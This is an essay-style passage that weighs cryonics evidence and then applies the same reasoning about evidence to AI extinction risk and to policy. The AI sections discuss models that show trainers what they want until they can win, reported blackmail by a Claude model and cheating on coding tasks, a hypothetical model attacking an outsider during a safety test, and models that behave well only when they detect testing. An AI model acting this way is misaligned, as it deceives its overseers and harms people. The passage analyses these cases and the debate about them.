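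People who decline cryonics because they say they have no idea of the odds are still implying something about the odds. If you would value revival at $2.5 million and you turn it down at $125,000, you are acting as if the chance were below 5%. But you may also turn it down at 20% because you don't much want to wake up among strangers in 2125, so refusal only puts a limit on p × V, the chance of revival times its value to you. One commenter did estimate all ten of Hanson's steps, reached 0.0000135%, and called it "around one-in-one-billion, which seems about right to me". That figure is actually about one in seven million. The commenter's decision would be the same either way, but the feeling that the answer was about right evidently didn't come from the multiplication.

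### Can an untested procedure be right?

Jeff Kaufman (2014), in *Cryonics As Untested Medical Procedure*, raises an objection that the absence-of-evidence rule doesn't answer. People normally get a complicated procedure to work by trying it, seeing what went wrong, and trying again. Cryonicists can't see whether a preservation worked, so they can only check for and fix the failures they already know about, such as ice crystals tearing up the synapses. Perhaps memory also depends on where proteins sit inside the cells, or on chemical tags attached to those proteins, and nobody has thought to protect those.

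Kaufman asks readers to imagine that the inventors of IVF could do nothing beyond combining egg and sperm. They would have worked out the best method they could and started freezing what they hoped were fertilised eggs. When others could finally complete the process years later, the eggs would probably be unusable because something had been wrong from the start. He thinks a brain is a much harder case, and that even "more likely than not" is wildly optimistic.

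Cryonicists can partly answer Kaufman's argument. An IVF egg has to function, whereas a preserved brain only has to contain enough information for somebody to work out what was there, and future engineers may be able to recover a lot from a damaged original. Brain preservation can therefore succeed despite more damage, but nobody knows how much more, so Kaufman's argument is still a good reason to distrust high estimates for the third step in Hanson's table, whether preservation saves enough information.

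a good reason to distrust high estimates for the third step in Hanson's table, whether preservation saves enough information.

Kaufman also says that researchers can improve a preservation method whenever they can show that it fails to preserve something the brain needs, because this gives them the feedback that cryonics usually lacks. Several groups have been getting such feedback.

### Evidence before any revival

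Preserving a brain is only worthwhile if memories can survive without continuous electrical activity, and *Structural brain preservation* (2024) gives good reasons to think that long-term memories can. Surgeons sometimes cool patients so deeply that the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients wake up with their memories and personalities largely unaffected. Some avalanche survivors have recovered from something similar. Very recent memories are probably more fragile.

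Researchers have also trained nematode worms, vitrified and revived them, and found that they kept what they had learned. Of these results, only this one tests whether a memory formed beforehand survives the full procedure. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026), co-written by one of the experimenters, notes that nobody has independently replicated the result and that the worm has about 300 neurons, compared with a human's 86 billion.

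The best evidence from mammals is more recent. *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (German, Akdaş and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on the mouse hippocampus, a part of the brain important for forming memories. The researchers soaked slices 0.35 mm thick in antifreeze chemicals, cooled them to −196 °C, kept them cold for ten minutes to seven days, and rewarmed them. Some mitochondria were swollen at first, but after ten hours the cells and synapses looked the same under an electron microscope as those in untreated slices.

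The vitrified slices also remained capable of long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses that neuroscientists think underlies learning. After a burst of stimulation, their responses rose to 138% of the earlier level, compared with 158% in untreated slices. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with seven or eight slices in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss. At rest, the vitrified slices used about a quarter less oxygen than fresh ones. Slices that got the antifreeze without the deep cooling showed nearly the same drop, so the damage seems to come from the antifreeze and not the cold.

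Whole brains were harder to preserve than slices. When the team pumped the chemicals in gradually, as they had with the slices, the brain shrank to about 45% of its normal mass and no synapse responded. The team then alternated the full-strength solution with one that put water back. Only about one run in three gave usable tissue, but potentiation in that tissue was normal. This supports Kaufman in two ways, since a method that looked sensible ruined the brain, and the team could fix the method only because they could test the result.

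German and colleagues say that their results have limited implications for cryonics. They started with healthy mice, whereas a cryonics patient's brain has usually been through a fatal illness and some time without blood flow. Their cooling and warming methods are already near the largest tissue size they can handle, and a human brain is roughly 3,000 times heavier than a mouse's. Potentiation also shows only that synapses can still strengthen, which doesn't establish that they have kept the changes made by earlier learning. The results are still evidence on Hanson's third step, and *Biostasis*, a 2024 research roadmap, had predicted that tests of function in whole brains would come largely after tests of structure.

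Suppose you would have given a result like this a 90% chance if cryonics will work and a 60% chance if it won't. A 20% prior that cryonics will work would then rise to about 27%. These numbers are only illustrative, but the chance of seeing the result if cryonics won't work has to be fairly high. Even if healthy mouse tissue recovers perfectly, cryonics could still fail in many other ways, such as the company going bankrupt.

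Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 neuroscientists about a brain preserved under ideal conditions, first with chemical fixatives and then with cold. The neuroscientists' median estimate of the probability that someone could in theory decode at least some long-term memories from it was 41%. Their median estimate for a working digital emulation of the whole brain, which is closer to what a cryonics customer wants, was 40%.

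The median of 41% doesn't reflect much of a consensus, because the answers had two peaks, near 10% and near 75%. The median was 30% among specialists in memory storage and 50% among the other neuroscientists, though the difference could be due to chance. Only 12% of the specialists and 7% of the others whom the team contacted replied. The question assumed an ideal preservation, so the answers don't cover the first two steps in Hanson's table.

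In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, McKenzie (2026) asked 334 American doctors a similar question, and their median estimate was 25.5%. Doctors who knew more about preservation gave higher estimates, perhaps because what they learned persuaded them or because enthusiasts read more about it. Few doctors study how brains store memories, so the neuroscientists' answers probably deserve more weight.

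Replacing Hanson's 50% for the third step with the neuroscientists' 40% lowers his total from 4% to a little over 3%. If experiments made that step certain, the total would only double, to about 8%. The larger problem in his table is the 15% chance that an organisation looks after the patient for long enough, which no experiment on brain tissue can change. Hanson suggests using chemical fixation, so that brains could be stored close to room temperature without nitrogen refills. He thinks this would raise the total to 18%, although it would make restarting the biological brain harder and leave the patient relying on emulation. Alcor, the organisation that Merkle recommends, dates from 1972, so it has lasted a little over half as long as his trial would take.

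## The same argument applied to AI risk

*When Science Can't Help* ends with a joke about a species that learns its theory was wrong by dying out. Cryonics is a very different experiment, because if it fails, only the customers lose, and later generations can learn from the failure. If somebody builds an AI more capable than humanity to find out whether it is safe, the experiment itself is the danger. There is no control group, because people who never agreed to take part would die with everyone else if the AI turned out to be unsafe.

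Applied to AI, the argument also leads to the opposite kind of action. People who accept it about cryonics sign up before the evidence comes in, while people who accept it about AI want others to stop an experiment already under way. The deadline is also harder to estimate than the length of a human life, because nobody knows which AI system will be the first that could defeat humanity.

Yudkowsky doesn't mention AI in the joke, and elsewhere in the essay it appears only in the quotation from John McCarthy. By his own account he had been working since 2001 on how to keep a powerful AI from killing everyone, so he may well have had AI in mind when he wrote the joke. The closest later parallel is his 2023 TED talk, which is on the EA Forum as *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. In it he says that people could probably solve the problem with "unlimited time and unlimited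 retries", which science usually assumes they have, but that nobody can learn from a mistake that has killed everyone. He doesn't refer to the 2008 essay in the talk or in the 2024 dialogue described next, so the arguments are similar but the essay's influence on the later ones is undocumented.

### Past payouts as evidence

The dialogue *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* is about people who offer past results as proof against theory. A spokesperson for an investment scheme announces that everyone who withdrew their money after two years got back 144% of it, a return of 20% a year. The spokesperson calls this an observation and dismisses doubts as mere theory.

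An epistemologist replies that nobody has observed the next payout either. To predict future payouts from past ones, you need a belief about the man who runs the fund, and "he is honest" is as much a theory about hidden facts as "he is scheming". A schemer would also pay early investors, because their profits attract new investors.

Some made-up numbers show how little the payouts prove. Suppose that one in ten funds promising a reliable 20% a year is honest. An honest fund is certain to pay for the first two years, and a fraudulent one has an 80% chance of lasting that long. After two years of payouts, the probability that the fund is honest is:

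(0.10 × 1) / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 0.12

The payouts have raised it from 10% to 12%.

The spokesperson then complains that the epistemologist's warning is unfalsifiable because the epistemologist won't say whether the scheme will collapse within two years. The epistemologist replies that if one person says a coin always lands heads and another says it is fair, a single toss could disprove only the first claim, but that is no reason to believe it.

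Yudkowsky applies this argument to AI through a listener who imagines five stages. In the first, models are too weak for their motives to matter. In the second, some talk openly about crude plans to harm people, and companies train them to stop. In the third, models have more coherent goals, but training can still suppress the ones they express. In the fourth, models know what their trainers want to see and show it to them. In the fifth, they act because they expect to win. People who see good behaviour in the fourth stage can't infer much about the fifth.

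A reader who later reviewed the dialogue couldn't find anyone who argued as crudely as the spokesperson. A bigger problem with the analogy is that we have no record of past superintelligences to consult. We distrust funds that never have a bad year because we know how many of them turned out to be frauds, and the epistemologist himself says we have to judge the scheme by what kinds of people and schemes are common in the world. The parable shows that good behaviour by today's models can't settle the question, but it doesn't provide a starting probability.

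### One critical try

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares put the argument at the centre of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide AI development into the period before AI can kill everyone or resist correction and the period after. Engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, but those ideas have to work on the first try in the second.

Joe Carlsmith draws the dividing line more precisely in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. He defines the first critical try as the first point, if there is one, at which AIs have a decisive strategic advantage over humanity, meaning roughly that they could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. By this definition, whether there is a critical try depends on what the AIs could do, and people may get plenty of practice beforehand.

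In a post of 4 May 2026 on what he calls "irretrievability", Yudkowsky compares the problem to launching a space probe. NASA's engineers knew that they couldn't physically reach the Viking 1 lander on Mars to fix it, so they built it to accept new software by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to help maintain the battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another instruction. The engineers had a way to correct mistakes, but this mistake destroyed it. An AI that resists correction would put its developers in the same position.

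Critics often take the argument to mean that experiments on weaker systems are useless. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano complained in 2022 that Yudkowsky equivocates between saying that you must succeed on the first critical try and that you can't learn anything before it. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for Asterisk, objected that if progress is continuous, people will get more than one try.

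*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to Collier's review, argues that earlier work is relevant but insufficient. If astronomers discovered an asteroid so late that there was time for only one mission to deflect it, engineers would still use everything they had learned from earlier spacecraft. But they would have only one chance, because a miss would kill everyone, however closely the mission resembled previous ones.

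That seems right, but it makes the argument more modest. Almost everyone can agree that some failures would be final. The disagreement is about how much of what engineers learn from weaker systems will still hold for the dangerous ones, and the phrase "one critical try" doesn't settle that. The answer could differ between problems, such as getting a model to follow instructions and finding out whether it is hiding its goals.

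### Why a safe test is hard to design

If nobody can safely run the full experiment, a model of it might do instead. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what such a model would need. They consider an extreme version of Goodhart's law but don't say whether it is true. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Under the extreme version, almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it far enough.

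The argument they examine has four steps. First, people can't specify their values perfectly. Second, an AI with a slightly wrong goal has reasons to take apart its surroundings for resources. Third, humans depend on those surroundings, so enough disruption kills them. Fourth, a powerful enough AI will get around any restrictions by persuading people to act for it, copying itself, breaking the restrictions or doing something nobody foresaw.

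A model that could test this argument has to contain the things it is about. To take their simpler example, if someone says a rocket will miss the moon because the moon moves, a model with a stationary moon can't show whether they are right. In the AI case:

- Human concerns such as happiness or harm can't be ready-made labels that the AI simply reads off.
- Almost everything in the environment must be open to modification or dismantling.
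- Some outcome must represent human extinction.
- The AI must have at least one of the ways round restrictions.

The modellers must also have tried to represent the real world with some accuracy. These conditions rule out most existing test environments. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, for instance, an AI exploited the scoring by going in circles, which is a real example of a badly specified goal. But the game has nothing that corresponds to the end of humanity, and the AI can't take the racecourse apart.

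Each condition makes the model more complicated, and researchers can only prove things about a model if they can work out its best strategies. The real world meets every condition except that one. Experiments may require building increasingly powerful AI, which adds to the risk if there is one. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that AI-caused extinction "might be a phenomenon invisible to existing scientific methods".

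This is a harder form of the 2008 essay's problem, because someone who survived could eventually test all of Yudkowsky's examples there. The difficulty isn't evidence that the risk is high, since a harmless technology could be just as hard to model. The conclusion is also only a possibility. The paper suggests that researchers might split the question into parts they can study separately, and Coast Runners shows how that could work for one of those parts.

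### The charge that nobody can prove it wrong

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, blame the theory for the lack of evidence. The three founders of the AI company Mechanize ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that makes testable predictions about systems that come before a hostile superintelligence, not for the superintelligence itself. They say that the book offers parables instead. They add that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike anything in its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly words from a model tell you little about its goals, because companies trained it to be friendly.

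Barnett and colleagues say you could explain away anyone's behaviour this way. A coworker who brings cookies to the office might be generous, or might be planning to poison everyone, but you would still eat a cookie unless you had specific evidence of a plot.

The stories of the cookies and the Ponzi scheme have the same structure. Someone does something nice that either a kind or a sinister motive could explain, and we decide between the motives using what we already know about colleagues or about funds with impossible returns. Each side has picked a case where we know the answer. Nobody has comparable experience of AIs powerful enough to win a conflict with humanity, so neither story shows which case is the better guide to AI.

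Barnett and colleagues argue that engineers make technologies safe by releasing them, finding problems and fixing them, and that this has worked for AI. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, OpenAI's language models became much more controllable without anyone solving alignment in general. They also doubt that there is a sharp line between AIs that are easy to shut down and AIs that could take over the world. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They expect AIs to spend some time in that middle range, where people can still correct them.

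This is good evidence that iteration improves the systems people have. But a gradual increase in power doesn't guarantee that failures will show up gradually. According to the critical reply *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, an AI may not try to escape or take over unless it knows that it can. If so, both sides should expect weak systems not to try, and by the rule about absence of evidence, the lack of attempts is barely evidence for either side.

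Defenders of the pessimistic forecast also have a more general reply. Suppose one person expects AI to become steadily more capable and mostly helpful until it kills everyone, and another expects the same progress but no deaths. Every observation before that point fits both forecasts equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them don't change. The objection that the pessimistic forecast can't be tested therefore applies equally to the optimistic one.

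The reply is correct, but it doesn't justify confidence in the pessimistic forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however people train it. Someone who understands minds well enough to say that should be able to predict something surprising before such an AI exists, just as an astronomer who forecasts an impact can tell you where to point the telescope. If they can't, nobody can check the theory for mistakes, and the allowance for errors in the argument has to stay large.

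Jakub Kraus, who reviewed the book for Lawfare in December 2025, calls its thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. That is a fair reason to reject near-certainty, but not to treat the risk as negligible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may want many of the same precautions as someone who puts it at 95%.

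### Evidence from weaker systems

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took a position between these two in a 2023 statement of its views on AI safety. It accepted that some serious problems might appear only once systems are advanced enough to understand their situation or deceive people. But it thought researchers couldn't learn enough "from the armchair alone" and needed to study powerful models to find out how hard the safety problem is. It planned to prepare for the problem being easy, intermediate or very hard, and to raise the alarm if the evidence suggested it was very hard.

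This approach makes sense if warning signs come before disaster. Its weakness is that the company has to build some of the systems it is worried about in order to study them, and it earns money from building them. The approach also depends on people recognising a bad result and being willing to stop.

In an online appendix to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list bad results that have already occurred, including blackmail by a Claude model and regular cheating on coding tasks by another. They say these cases fit their theory that AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are distinctly human.

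Pessimists who count such cases as evidence that alignment is very hard also have to accept that their absence would have been evidence against it. Suppose misconduct like this had a 90% chance of appearing by now if alignment is very hard, and a 60% chance if it is manageable. For someone who starts at even odds, seeing the misconduct raises the probability that alignment is very hard to 60%, and not seeing it would have lowered the probability to 20%. With these illustrative numbers, the misconduct is real but modest evidence.

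A more serious case would be a model that attacked a real outsider during a safety test, even after researchers told it that the target had nothing to do with the test. Suppose that when researchers asked it separately, the model said such an attack would be harmful. Suppose also that its successors attacked less often but remarked more often that they were being tested.

Pessimists could point out that the model gave the right answer about harm and still did the wrong thing, so training it to express good values hadn't been enough. Optimists could reply that people had found the problem in a system they could still control, and that later models did better. They could add that human criminals attack strangers too, and that one such attack is very different from a plan to take over the world.

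The result for the successors would matter most to the dispute, but it would be ambiguous. They might have learned to behave better, or they might behave better only when they suspect a test, or both could be partly true. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* says that the most advanced models probably know when they are being tested. The more their good behaviour depends on knowing this, the more developers lose the feedback that makes iteration work. Kaufman's objection to cryonics applies here too, because people can only fix the failures they can see.

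### Acting before the evidence is complete

Governments face the same choice on behalf of people who disagree about all of this. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls it the "evidence dilemma". Its second edition, from February 2026, warns that acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

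In February 2025, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks altogether. They pointed out that tobacco companies had called for more evidence to delay regulation. They proposed starting with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to report incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

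Rishi Bommasani and colleagues defended evidence-based policy in the journal *Science* that July, but also wanted governments to help generate the evidence. They proposed more testing before release, more openness from companies and legal protection for outside researchers. The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Such rules are useful whichever side is right about extinction, and they impose little burden compared with a ban. But if Kovarik and colleagues are right that the decisive result might come only from building the dangerous system, these rules can't produce it.

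Yudkowsky wants governments to act without waiting for that result. In his TED talk, he called for an international ban on large AI training runs and said a six-month moratorium would be too short to close the gap.

People would keep dying during any delay, at a rate of 150,000 a day according to the 2008 essay. If a safe superintelligence would end all death as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would mean about 55 million deaths. Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people, so on a simple count of people alive now, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. This threshold would be lower if the count included future generations and higher if it included the other things people lose by waiting.

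The threshold is low enough that someone quite sceptical of Yudkowsky and Soares could still favour a pause. But the calculation assumes that the delay reduces the risk, which it may not. If only the more careful companies stop, less careful ones may catch up, and a year's delay doesn't reduce the risk if nobody learns anything about alignment during it. A government that pauses too early can at least lift the pause later, though it may find it hard to persuade other countries to join a second one.
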